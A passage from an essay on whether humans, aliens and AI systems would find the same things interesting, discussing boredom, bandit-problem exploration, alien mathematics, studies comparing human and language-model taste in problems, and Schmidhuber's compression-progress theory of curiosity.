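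His main claim is that humans value a steady trickle of mid-level novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have made us prone to boredom because our ancestors did better when they explored, but we now want novelty whether or not it is useful, just as people enjoy sex while using contraception. He is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, and suspects that the actual brain mechanism is cruder and responds to things like repetition, predictability and effort.

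### Five alien civilisations

Some aliens might have no preference for novelty as such. Yudkowsky suggests that every member of their civilisation might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered, over and over, and perhaps leave unconscious machines to search for a better one. These aliens needn't be stupid. They would switch if the machines found a better game, but until then they have no reason to give up the best one they know for one that is probably worse.

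A second civilisation might get bored, but have a finer idea than ours of what counts as the same thing. For these aliens, a game becomes a new game when a pixel changes shade. They would consider their lives varied, while to us they would seem to do the same thing for a million years. They might even agree with us that "boring" means "the same thing again", and disagree only about what counts as the same.

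Aliens with no fear of life becoming too simple might give up games and turn themselves into "orgasmium", a joking name for matter that does nothing but experience pleasure.

There could also be aliens who get bored more easily than we do. They might look at one day of one human's life and never bother with the rest of us. To them, we would seem much like the aliens who count shades of pixel. We would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic, because nobody in it would play a game for long enough to get good at it.

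Finally, an alien species might want what Yudkowsky thinks we want, a stream of mid-level novelty, measured by what one still has to learn. Each civilisation might then find the other worth visiting. Human visitors would see that alien art was creative and well made by a standard they recognised, but it would be unlike any art they had seen.

In this last case, the two species must have similar standards but different pasts. If their pasts also matched, the tourists would have nothing new to see. Some of what delights the tourists may have bored the locals for centuries, so the two species could call quite different things interesting at the same time, as Mara and Quill did. They could still recommend things to each other, because each could work out what the other would find new. But learning about our past would not help the aliens who count shades of pixel to enjoy what we enjoy.

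The pixel aliens have a word for whatever makes them drop an activity. Hare's missionary could translate it as "boring", although they would apply it to very little that bores us. The aliens who replay one game might have no such word. At most they would have a term for a game that a better one has replaced.

### Words marked for a species

Yudkowsky says the pixel aliens' civilisation would be "human::boring". Programmers use a double colon to show which of several things with the same name they mean. Yudkowsky explained the idea behind the notation in 2008, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, on the site Read the Sequences.

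His example is the old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist, whom he calls Fred, thinks that the monster is bound to prefer her, since anyone can see that she has soft skin instead of slimy scales. Fred treats sexiness as if it depended only on the woman. In fact it takes two inputs, an admirer and an entity, and returns a number from zero upwards:

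Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

Yudkowsky describes sexiness as a two-place function, which takes an admirer and an entity. He says that each admirer can equally well be treated as having a one-place function, which takes only an entity. Fred uses Sexiness_20934, and a monster named Bloogah uses Sexiness_72546. In his example, a woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on Bloogah's, while a slime mould scores 3 on Bloogah's. Fred and Bloogah can agree on all these scores, because each function is a fixed mathematical object defined without reference to whoever uses it. That Fred chooses partners by Sexiness_20934 is a separate fact about him.

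A technique called currying connects the two descriptions. If you give the function "plus" only the number 2, you get a new function that adds 2 to any number. Likewise, if you give Sexiness only an admirer, you get that admirer's one-place function.

In this notation, the reef's scores for Mara and Quill are Interesting(Mara, reef) = 9 and Interesting(Quill, reef) = 2. Fixing the first argument as Mara gives a function of the object alone, Mara::interesting. This function gives the reef a 9 no matter who computes it, and with practice Quill could apply it as well as Mara does. He could then truthfully say that the reef is Mara::interesting and still choose to go back to his paperclips.

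Yudkowsky thinks the argument over Twin Earth rests on a similar confusion. Suppose the concept "water" takes in a world and returns whatever the clear liquid there is. Then Oscar and his double have the same concept, which returns H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But if "water" means the result of applying that concept to Earth, Twin Earth has no water. Yudkowsky sees no point in arguing over which meaning is the right one. This dismisses Putnam too quickly, because only the second meaning explains why Oscar would be wrong to call XYZ "water".

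The notation makes the reference of these words fairly clear. When a human calls an alien civilisation boring, her word refers to human::boring, even if none of its members are bored. When the aliens call it fascinating, they apply a different function. Both statements may be true, though the two species could still fight over what to do with a galaxy. If "interesting" is a two-place word, an instruction to make the future interesting doesn't specify an evaluator. A machine that evaluates things for itself might use itself as the evaluator, much as Fred assumed that the monster shared his taste.

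However, "boring" also depends on what the evaluator has already seen and learned, so its function needs a third input that Fred's doesn't. Fred can judge a woman by her looks, but nobody can tell from a game alone whether it is boring, because the same level may be new on Monday and stale by Friday. So human::boring has to be a rule for judging an activity given somebody's past, rather than a fixed list of boring things, and people who follow the same rule will call different things boring.

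The notation also does not represent the merit reading of "interesting". It describes the standards evaluators actually use. Grimm would say that some of those standards are better than others, and the notation leaves that question open.

### A problem with two levers

Yudkowsky warns against assuming that every intelligent alien would have something like our boredom. He agrees that any agent that doesn't know everything must divide its efforts between exploration, which means trying options to find out how good they are, and exploitation, which means using the best option found so far. But he says that human boredom is only one way of exploring, and not the most efficient.

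We can test this claim with a simple calculation, using what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A player has two levers. Lever A pays out a coin on 90 per cent of pulls and lever B on 50 per cent, but the player doesn't know these figures. It wants to collect as many coins as it can in a fixed number of pulls, T. It has to try B often enough to be confident that B is worse, but every pull of B after that wastes a chance to pull A.

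Suppose B has paid out on half of its pulls so far. The player's worry is that B is really as good as A and has had bad luck. A lever that pays half the time produces a win followed by a loss with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A lever that pays 90 per cent of the time does so with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each such pair of results therefore multiplies the odds in favour of bad luck by 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so a single pull multiplies them by the square root of that, 0.6. After n pulls, the odds have shrunk by a factor of 0.6ⁿ. Wrongly giving up on the better lever could cost a number of coins proportional to T, so the player should continue until 0.6ⁿ is about 1/T. This gives

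n ≈ ln T / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 1.96 × ln T

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no strategy can do better than this in the long run if it has to work well whatever the levers' true rates are. The necessary exploration grows with the logarithm of the horizon, the total number of pulls. The formula is only approximate for short games.

| Total pulls | Pulls of the worse lever | Share of all pulls |
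|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 1.35% |
| 10,000 | 18.0 | 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 0.023% |
| 1,000,000 | 27.0 | 0.0027% |

When the game becomes a thousand times longer, the player needs only twice as much exploration, so the share of its pulls spent exploring falls by a factor of 500. In the longest game it pulls lever A about 999,973 times. Its goal includes no penalty for monotony, whereas a human player would be desperate for a change within the hour. If the player were told both rates at the start, it would never pull lever B, though a human might do so just for a change.

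*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the same pattern in a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use one galaxy and a million years to try every plausible recipe, without repeating any. Once further improvements had become negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

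### Changing worlds and long searches

The calculation assumes that the levers never change. Suppose instead that someone randomlyLreassigns the two payout rates every thousand pulls and tells the player when this happens, but not which lever has which rate. The player must start learning again each time, so it makes about 13,500 exploratory pulls in a million instead of 27. Exploration stays at 1.35 per cent of all pulls however long the game lasts. Without the announcements, the player would also have to keep checking whether the rates had changed. The cheesecake example excludes such changes by assuming that a recipe's tastiness stays the same once the eater has learned it.

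So an agent in a changing world may never stop exploring. But this player only keeps checking which of the same two levers is better now, which is quite different from Yudkowsky's steady trickle of new insights. A powerful agent might also prefer to stop its surroundings from changing, so that it no longer had to check.

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* raised a different difficulty. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, stops exploring because it has exhausted the possibilities. While most possibilities are still unexplored, any efficient searcher will avoid repeating what it has already tried, and the commenter took this avoidance to be boredom. On this view, boredom has instrumental value for agents with almost any goal. The commenter saw no good reason to think that such boredom would lead to a worthless future.

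Having more options means more exploration. With 10,000 levers like B, the player would have to try each of them about 27 times in a game of a million pulls, so exploration would take up 27 per cent of the game. In a game of a billion pulls, the share would fall to about 0.04 per cent. A civilisation with a great many options might therefore explore for ages before it settled down, which would matter to anyone living during that time.

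But the agent's goal determines where it searches. A paperclip maximiser would explore alloys, mines and factory designs, and would compose a string quartet only if that might lead to more paperclips. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, says that even an AI that experienced boredom wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human. The commenter may be right that all capable agents will tend to avoid unproductive repetition, but that wouldn't show that their word for it had the same extension as ours, because what counts as unproductive depends on the goal.

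A designer could also build boredom into a machine. According to an article in Scientific American, AI researchers have argued that machines might need a boredom module to learn better on their own. If Anyone Builds It describes an alternative, in which an agent estimates how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigates when that seems worth the effort. The estimate can allow for surprises. Such an agent might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up odd patches of soil only when digging is easy, because it has learned that such searches sometimes turn up something useful. It would have no more reason to want to feel curious than a driver has to want a drug that makes opening car doors delightful.

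Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, though not a certain one. They allow that the large language models behind today's chatbots may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also predict that an AI that starts with a drive to explore might well replace it with something more efficient. This prediction needs a qualification, which they partly supply in a footnote. They argue that a machine that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that seeks happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued exploration for its own sake would refuse to give it up. The bandit calculation shows only that an agent without such a value needn't acquire one.

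### What boredom does for people

A psychological theory of boredom bears on both sides of this argument. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps people manage the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. In three experiments, the researchers varied how much information participants could get from their immediate task. Participants felt more bored when the task offered little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more.

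These results support the commenter's view that boredom serves a function. But the paper also suggests that information is so important to learning that seeking it may have become valuable in itself, apart from any immediate reward, through evolution or as a person grows up. Yudkowsky gives much the same account of how a means became an end.

The experiments do not show whether people want novelty for its own sake. Someone who explores when bored may be hoping, perhaps without realising it, to find something better. In a more direct test, researchers would tell people exactly what each option pays, convince them that the payoffs will not change, and see whether they still give up money for variety. Even a clear result would apply only to humans.

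### Hanson's objection

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boring or only his own. Hanson wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they still get money, sex and status. They may want a new car every year and a promotion every two years, but as signs of status rather than chances to learn.

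Hanson suspects that what Yudkowsky's notation calls "human::boring" is really "Eliezer::boring". This is a serious problem for the notation, which assumes that members of a species are similar enough to share a label. Another commenter illustrated the point by comparing people who enjoy thousands of rounds of the racing game *Mario Kart* with people who must have each new *Final Fantasy*. If a friendly AI gave the first group an endless supply of ever more complex games, it would waste resources on something they didn't want.

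One reply to Hanson was that he had overlooked the variety in these lives, since the people he described don't eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Others suggested that a devoted player of *Mario Kart* notices small differences that a newcomer would miss, or that playing against friends makes every round new. Football players who practise the same kick are learning too, though they may not think of it that way. Another commenter proposed that people hold Yudkowsky's ideal when they think about life in the abstract, even if it has little effect on what they do each day.

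These replies make his account fit more people, but if someone can find novelty in the hundredth showing of the same film, almost any life will contain enough of it. The aliens who are satisfied by a new shade of pixel could likewise say that we aren't looking at their games closely enough. We have to decide which differences count before we can say that they repeat themselves and the *Mario Kart* player doesn't. Yudkowsky's test is whether there is something left to learn, but players can learn to tell shades of colour apart, and he doesn't explain why this learning shouldn't count.

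Hanson only sketches familiar types of people, so he doesn't establish how many of them are indifferent to novelty. But his sketch does show that Yudkowsky needed evidence for what he said about people in general, and Yudkowsky's essay offers mostly his own reflections.

### The wider thesis

Eleven days after the essay on boredom, Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*, also on Read the Sequences. Its thesis is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human values reliably and in detail, including the values we use to revise our other values. He argues that losing any one of several human values would ruin everything.

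He first imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single perfected experience across all the space it can reach. In another example, a mind has the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. He also describes a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a machine is possible.

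An opponent might call this narrow-minded, since aliens or machines could find their own goals very interesting. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. But he thinks that wanting the future to be strange and varied is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't share it, and would have no reason to bring about such a future. Someone who expects runaway machines to make the universe interesting, whatever they want, is judging the result by a human standard that the machines need not share.

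The boredom example first has to show that capable minds won't come to share this value merely because exploration is useful. The bandit problem supports this for an agent with a fixed goal and no prior liking for novelty. The objections about changing worlds and long searches don't overturn it, because exploration in those cases serves the agent's goal, not ours.

The other claim, that a future without boredom would be almost worthless, is much less certain. Some people would see a great deal of good in a universe full of conscious beings enjoying the best experience anyone ever discovered, even if they repeated it forever. A commenter on the earlier essay saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium once we had met our obligations to others. If the beings didn't remember the previous rounds, each round might feel as good to them as the first. Hanson's contented people might not miss much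 in such a future. Yudkowsky's intuition that the repeats add almost nothing may be widely shared, but he doesn't argue for it separately. It is a further question how much value survives when a mind shares most of our values but not all of them.

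## Whether other minds would pick out the same mathematics

If any subject could interest both us and the aliens who count shades of pixel, it would probably be mathematics. Reefs and jokes are particular to a planet or a culture, but 317 is prime everywhere. The mathematician G. H. Hardy used that example in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) to argue that mathematical facts don't depend on how our minds are made. Different minds could still care about different facts, though. There are infinitely many truths about numbers, and a machine that printed them one after another would produce very little that a mathematician wanted to read.

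Hardy separately argued that a serious theorem must connect significant ideas, which he thought have generality and depth. A general idea turns up in many mathematical constructions and helps to prove theorems of different kinds. Depth is harder to define, but Hardy pictured ideas as lying in layers, with irrational numbers such as √2 deeper than whole numbers. He contrasted serious theorems with the fact that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of themselves written backwards (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). He thought this fact would suit a puzzle column but had nothing in it for a mathematician. It also depends on our writing numbers in base ten, so aliens who used base eight would have no reason to notice it.

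### Minsky's counting machines

*Communication with Alien Intelligence*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985), gives a reason to expect that aliens would share at least our basic ideas about number. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had set out to examine all possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite table of rules. They started with the smallest tables and got through a few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few others all made a string of symbols one longer, over and over.

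Minsky took this to be the beginning of arithmetic. A machine that counted in a similar but not identical way would have to be much more complicated, so any search that starts with simple things will find ordinary counting long before it finds an alternative. He called this the sparseness principle: two similar things produced by relatively simple processes tend to be identical. He argued that evolution also produces simple things first, so it should lead aliens to the same arithmetic.

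He supported the principle by trying to alter arithmetic slightly. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Once they have made everything consistent again, they have only renamed the numbers. Or suppose they treat 139 and 145 as the same number. Then the difference, 6, must be zero, so 4 plus 5 is 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but a shepherd could not count sheep with it.

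Minsky also applied the principle to words. He thought it unlikely that two people could mean different things by "green" and never find out. If two meanings look the same from the outside, one is probably far more complicated than the other, and both people will have built the simpler one. This would help with "interesting" only if interest were a simple idea. Minsky warned that we can't tell by introspection which of our ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

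Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and said they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings. His experiment also has a problem, because he decided which machines had done something interesting. Tam, who loves a complete record, might have preferred a machine that kept repeating the same loop.

A mind can have an idea without finding it interesting. Minsky remarked that most children find arithmetic dull. If Davis was right that people dismiss as obvious whatever they already take for granted, the ideas that every mind shares might be the ones two civilisations would least want to discuss.

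### Wolfram's larger space

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has also spent years running simple programs to see what they do, but has come to nearly the opposite conclusion about aliens. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he claims that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those in a human brain. On this view, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as ours but have no connection with human purposes. He thinks those purposes take up an infinitesimal part of the space of possible computations, and that other minds would sample different parts of it.

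Wolfram thinks the mathematics we sample depends a lot on history. *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016) gives the example of binary numbers, which now seem fundamental but would probably have puzzled François Viète, who helped to invent algebra in the sixteenth century. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram even doubts that every advanced intelligence would consider prime numbers significant, partly because so little human technology depends on them. This reason is weak, because large primes are essential to some widely used kinds of encryption, and mathematicians were fascinated by primes for two thousand years before anyone had a use for them.

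The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mind. Minsky refused to call storms and streams intelligent unless somebody could say how their intelligence resembled ours, and he reserved the word for things that solve hard problems, such as how to build a spaceship. Wolfram is willing to call a storm an alien intelligence. But a storm doesn't judge anything to be interesting or dull, so we can't infer from storms whether aliens who build telescopes would be interested in primes. Those aliens would have had to measure, count and predict, which might lead them to some of our mathematics.

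In a 2025 question-and-answer session, Wolfram guessed that minds differ so much that we are unlikely to meet one closely aligned with ours. He said he might be wrong, and nobody has a way to measure the difference. A search for aliens could easily mislead us about whether they share our mathematics, because astronomers who listen for sequences of primes will find only the aliens who send them. *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* points out that such searches have assumed that every civilisation shares mathematics as a language.

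*thoughts the unreasonable effectiveness of maths*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a former collaborator of Wolfram's who enumerated axiom systems, the sets of starting assumptions from which mathematicians prove theorems, and used a program to work out what followed from each. Most led nowhere. Group theory, the study of symmetry, appeared at around number 30,000, Boolean logic at 50,000, topology at 200,000 and set theory at 800,000. In between there seemed to be thousands of "alien" systems. An alien working through the same list would eventually reach our mathematics, as Minsky would expect. But it would also pass thousands of other systems, and simplicity alone can't explain why people developed group theory and ignored the systems near it on the list.

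### Which laws of logic have names

Wolfram has some evidence that human taste in mathematics is less accidental than his remarks about aliens suggest. In *A New Kind of Science*, he lists the theorems of basic logic in order of increasing complexity and marks the fourteen that textbooks usually name. The first is that "p and p" is equivalent to "p". He reports that, with one exception, the named theorems are exactly those that don't follow from earlier theorems in the list. The exception is the second of the two distributive laws, which are at positions 2813 and 2814. If this is right, textbook writers have unknowingly followed a rule that any mind could apply.

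His own ordering implies a second exception. Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". Double negation says that ¬¬a is a, and de Morgan's law lets us exchange "or" for "and" by negating everything. Both come before the associative laws, which allow us to move brackets. So once we have the associative law for "and", we can derive the one for "or":

a ∨ (b ∨ c) = ¬(¬a ∧ (¬b ∧ ¬c)) = ¬((¬a ∧ ¬b) ∧ ¬c) = (a ∨ b) ∨ c

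The same move turns one distributive law into the other, which is the exception Wolfram admits. So at most twelve of the fourteen named laws satisfy his rule, which is still a striking match in a list of more than 2,800 theorems.

The rule also depends on the order of the list. The absorption laws say that a ∧ (a ∨ b) and a ∨ (a ∧ b) both equal a. From these we can derive the first theorem:

a ∧ a = a ∧ (a ∨ (a ∧ b)) = a

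So "p and p is p" counts as new information only because it is shorter than the absorption laws and therefore comes before them. An alien notation could change which theorems are short, so two civilisations could both follow Wolfram's rule and select different theorems. Wolfram tries a different notation himself by rewriting logic with the single operation Nand, which means "not both". His rule then selects just six theorems, the last of them 539th in the list. He thinks they agree rather well with what a person might choose, but reports no test of this.

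Wolfram raises a further problem. The six Nand theorems are enough to derive all the others, so by his rule no later theorem could be interesting. That would be like losing interest in chess after learning how the pieces move. He suggests that a theorem may also be interesting if it follows from simpler ones only by a long proof.

### Telling a program what is interesting

Programs that explore mathematics can produce statements faster than anyone can read them, so their designers have had to specify what to look for. The best-known early example is AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1976. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for altering them and scoring how interesting the results were. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2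 is the sum of two primes. Minsky cited AM in his paper on aliens, and it looks like a small case of convergence.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that AM succeeded because the programming language Lisp is so closely related to mathematics. AM made small changes to pieces of Lisp code, and these often turned one meaningful mathematical concept into another. The same method did much worse when Lenat used it to look for new rules of thumb. People had also written AM's criteria for what counted as interesting, and only a reader who already knew about primes could see why a list of numbers with exactly two divisors was important.

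*On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, 2000) surveyed the measures used by five such programs. Between them, the programs checked whether a conjecture held in known examples, whether it was new, how surprising and complex it was, how widely it applied, and whether it helped with a task the user had set. Most of these measures depend on an evaluator, because a statement is new compared with what somebody has already seen and surprising compared with what somebody expected.

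*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write and improve formulas that score how interesting mathematical concepts are. These formulas led to better discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than measures written by hand. But the search favoured formulas that led to mathematics people had already written, so the results don't show whether a program without that target would have reached the same mathematics.

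### What mathematicians single out

Silvère Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, started from mathematicians' choices instead. He used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, and recorded which theorems its contributors marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and which had names. He then tried to predict these choices from features of each theorem that are visible before anyone has used it, such as the length of its statement and proof and the chain of earlier results it depends on.

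He scored each prediction by how often it ranked a chosen theorem above one that nobody had chosen, so that guessing scores 0.5. For the contributors' main results, weights fitted to their choices alone scored 0.783. A single set of weights shared by all three kinds of choice scored 0.758. The shared weights therefore kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91 per cent

of the predictive power above chance. For the curated lists and the named theorems they kept 99 and 98 per cent. Algebraists, probabilists and people in other subfields turned out to have no distinct preferences that his features could detect. Individual authors did have tastes of their own, but these were small.

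The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several subfields. These criteria are similar to Hardy's depth and generality, and to Wolfram's suggestion about long proofs. The weights also predicted the "100 theorems" in Metamath, a library that another community built on a different logical system, almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778).

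In Metamath, theorems named after people are mostly substantial, while those with other names, such as the commutative law, are mostly elementary. The shared weights failed on the elementary group, ranking it below theorems without names. Wolfram's fourteen laws are nearly all of this elementary kind, so a rule that explains why they have names may explain little about what mathematicians admire elsewhere.

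Gangloff learned little from a definition's form about whether contributors would single it out, and more from how it was later used. This fits what Wolfram says about binary numbers, whose importance became clear only after people found uses for them.

Gangloff calls the agreement evidence only of intersubjectivity, because people in one culture may have learned to value the same things. He treats a shared preference as more objective the more widely it holds, and tests whether this one also holds in other libraries and in ordinary research papers. But he studied only human mathematicians, most of whom learned from much the same textbooks.

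### People and language models rate the same problems

Language models might provide the missing comparison, since they are capable mathematicians and are not human. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics, recruited online, to rate school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each person rated ten problems from a set of eighteen and had to think about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models from five families rated the same problems. The researchers also surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, using harder problems.

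Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings of a random half of the people accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's. The best models did slightly better, perhaps because they were compared with the average of the whole group, which is less noisy than the average of half of it. There were only eighteen problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which almost any evaluator could tell from an olympiad question.

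The models matched the spread of human opinion much less well. The researchers measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to be as varied as people's. The figure was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group and 21.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Only one small model, Mistral 7B, came close to the human figure, at 12.4. Pooling four models lowered the figure to about 9, so the group had some of the variety that each model lacked.

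The models' interest ratings also followed their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. Difficulty ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in interest ratings for the average person, and about 90 per cent or more for the models designed to reason at length. Part of this gap may be noise, since one person's ten ratings are less steady than a model's repeated ones. But the gap suggests that some models were rating something close to difficulty, and agreed with people because hard competition problems are often interesting too, much as Oren the trader agreed with Mara about the reef.

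The models matched the human reasons less well than the human ratings. The olympiad participants said how important factors such as a simple and elegant statement were to them, and their answers covered the whole range from unimportant to very important. Most models, asked the same thing fifty times, gave only one or two different answers for each factor. Only two of the Mistral models reproduced the human pattern well. When the participants explained their ratings of particular problems, one of their most common reasons for interest was that the solution needed no sophisticated techniques. Gangloff's shared weights, by contrast, favour theorems that rest on a lot of earlier mathematics. Even human beings evidently judge competition problems and theorems by somewhat different standards.

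In a further experiment, three of the models wrote new competition problems, and thirty people rated the valid ones without knowing where they came from. People found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 60 for each model. But the strong agreement between models and people on human-written problems largely disappeared on the model-written ones. Even the best of the twelve models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, which accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

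### Why the models' agreement proves little

A model trained on our textbooks, lectures and forum arguments should share our taste in mathematics, because it learned from us. We would expect this whether or not minds that developed without us would share that taste, so the model's agreement with us is very weak evidence about them.

This can be true even if the models have memorised nothing. Gangloff tested a language model on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release, and it picked out the results stated in their introductions slightly better than it had for older papers. It had evidently learned something general about what mathematicians emphasise. That makes such models useful to people, and researchers already use them to guide open-ended searches by programs, but the models' general sense of human taste still comes from humans.

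Better evidence would come from a system that had never seen human mathematics or a human measure of interest. It would need its own reason to prefer some theorems to others, such as having to predict its surroundings with limited memory. Researchers could have it search the long list of axiom systems and see whether it picked out group theory or one of the alien systems nearby. Even then, they would have to check how much of the answer they had built into the system, as Lenat built in part of his by choosing Lisp.

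The recent successes of AI in research mathematics don't provide this evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that each resolve or make substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Mathematicians had decided that those problems were worth solving long before any model attempted them. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, more than most mathematicians read in years, so they may well ask a model which to read first. Mishra and colleagues raise the possibility that models' recommendations will influence what people later find interesting. If that happens, people and models will increasingly agree, and their agreement will be even weaker evidence about other minds.

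## A learning machine with a formula for interest

A program that had to predict its surroundings with limited memory would have a reason to prefer some patterns to others, even if it had never seen a human textbook. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has built and described such learners since 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes that data are interesting to a learner to the extent that it learns to describe them more briefly. He offers this as an account of curiosity in babies, scientists, comedians and machines.

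### Interest as saved bits

If you can predict something, you can describe it more briefly, because you need to record only the cases where your prediction was wrong. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, which fits into a short piece of code and lets a learner shorten all its records of falling apples. He calls an unusually large reduction of this kind a discovery.

In its simplest form, the reward that a learner gets at step t + 1 is

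r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

Here h is the learner's history, everything it has observed and done up to and including step t + 1. The compressor, p, is the program that encodes this history, with p(t) the version before the latest learning and p(t + 1) the version after. C is the number of bits needed to reproduce h exactly with a given compressor. The reward, r, is the number of bits needed with the old compressor minus the number needed with the new one, or compression progress. Both compressors are tested on the same history. If the old one were tested on the earlier, shorter history, the learner could seem to get worse just because it had observed more.

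Schmidhuber calls a thing beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting to an observer who is finding shorter ways to describe it. A face close to the average of the faces you have seen takes few bits to encode, so on his account you may find it beautiful and still be bored by it.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne is usually credited with the earlier finding that interest peaks at moderate complexity. Schmidhuber's formula predicts something similar but doesn't set an ideal level of complexity. A listener choosing her next song should avoid one she has just heard ten times, or one whose rhythm and harmony make no sense to her. Which songs lie in between depends on what she already knows. Schmidhuber remarks that people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't.

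### Two robots and three streams

Suppose two robots run the same learning program and use the same formula. The old robot has worked for years beside a machine that sends out one 50-bit signal over and over. The new robot has never met that signal. Both can already describe a run of identical bits, and any instruction of the form "repeat this so many times" costs either of them 20 bits. (The costs are invented, but the method of calculation is Schmidhuber's.)

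Each robot observes three streams of 1,000 bits. The first is all zeros, the second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the third is the 50-bit signal repeated 20 times. At first, the new robot has to copy out the third stream in full. Once it notices the repetition, it needs 50 bits for the signal and 20 bits for the instruction to repeat it. The old robot already has the signal in memory, so it needs only the instruction.

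| Stream | New robot, before and after | Reward | Old robot, before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 20, 20 | 0 | 20, 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000, 1,000 | 0 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeated signal | 1,000, 70 | 930 | 20, 20 | 0 |

If "interesting" means "yields a positive reward", the repeated signal is interesting to the new robot, and nothing is interesting to the old one. The robots share exactly the same definition, but what it applies to differs between them because they have different pasts.

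The new robot's interest won't last either. When it meets the signal again, it needs 20 bits both before and after, so it gets no reward. Learning in stages doesn't change the total. If the description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 600, then 150, then 70, the rewards are 400, 450 and 80, which again add up to 930. Nor can the robot gain by forgetting the signal and learning it again, since the subtraction takes the bits it loses off its reward. A stream of 1,000 bits can never yield more than about 1,000 bits of reward, so the robot has to find new data to get more.

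The zeros are dull only because both robots have met constant streams before. A robot that had not would save 980 bits on them and find them the most interesting thing in the table. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent sits in the dark and its visual input *soon* becomes totally predictable.

Coin tosses, by contrast, bore nearly every possible learner. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ streams of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ descriptions of 990 bits or less, so in any fixed code fewer than one stream in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. This is a rare point on which very different minds should agree, but they may still disagree about what is noise. As Schmidhuber points out, the digits of π look random to a learner that only gathers statistics, though a very short program generates all of them.

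A robot could also memorise the coin tosses and then "predict" them perfectly on a second showing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, therefore count the bits in the learner's model as well as the bits it needs to encode the data given the model. Memorising the tosses adds 1,000 bits to the model and removes 1,000 from the encoded data, so the total stays the same.

### The noisy television

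Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, used a simpler reward, the size of their prediction errors. He later wrote that this optimistically assumed a predictor would improve wherever its error was high. Where the world is random, the error stays high forever, and so does the reward. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement. The new system had a second predictor, which learned to forecast how much the first would change. Noise shifted the first predictor back and forth but changed it little in the long run, and the second could learn to predict this.

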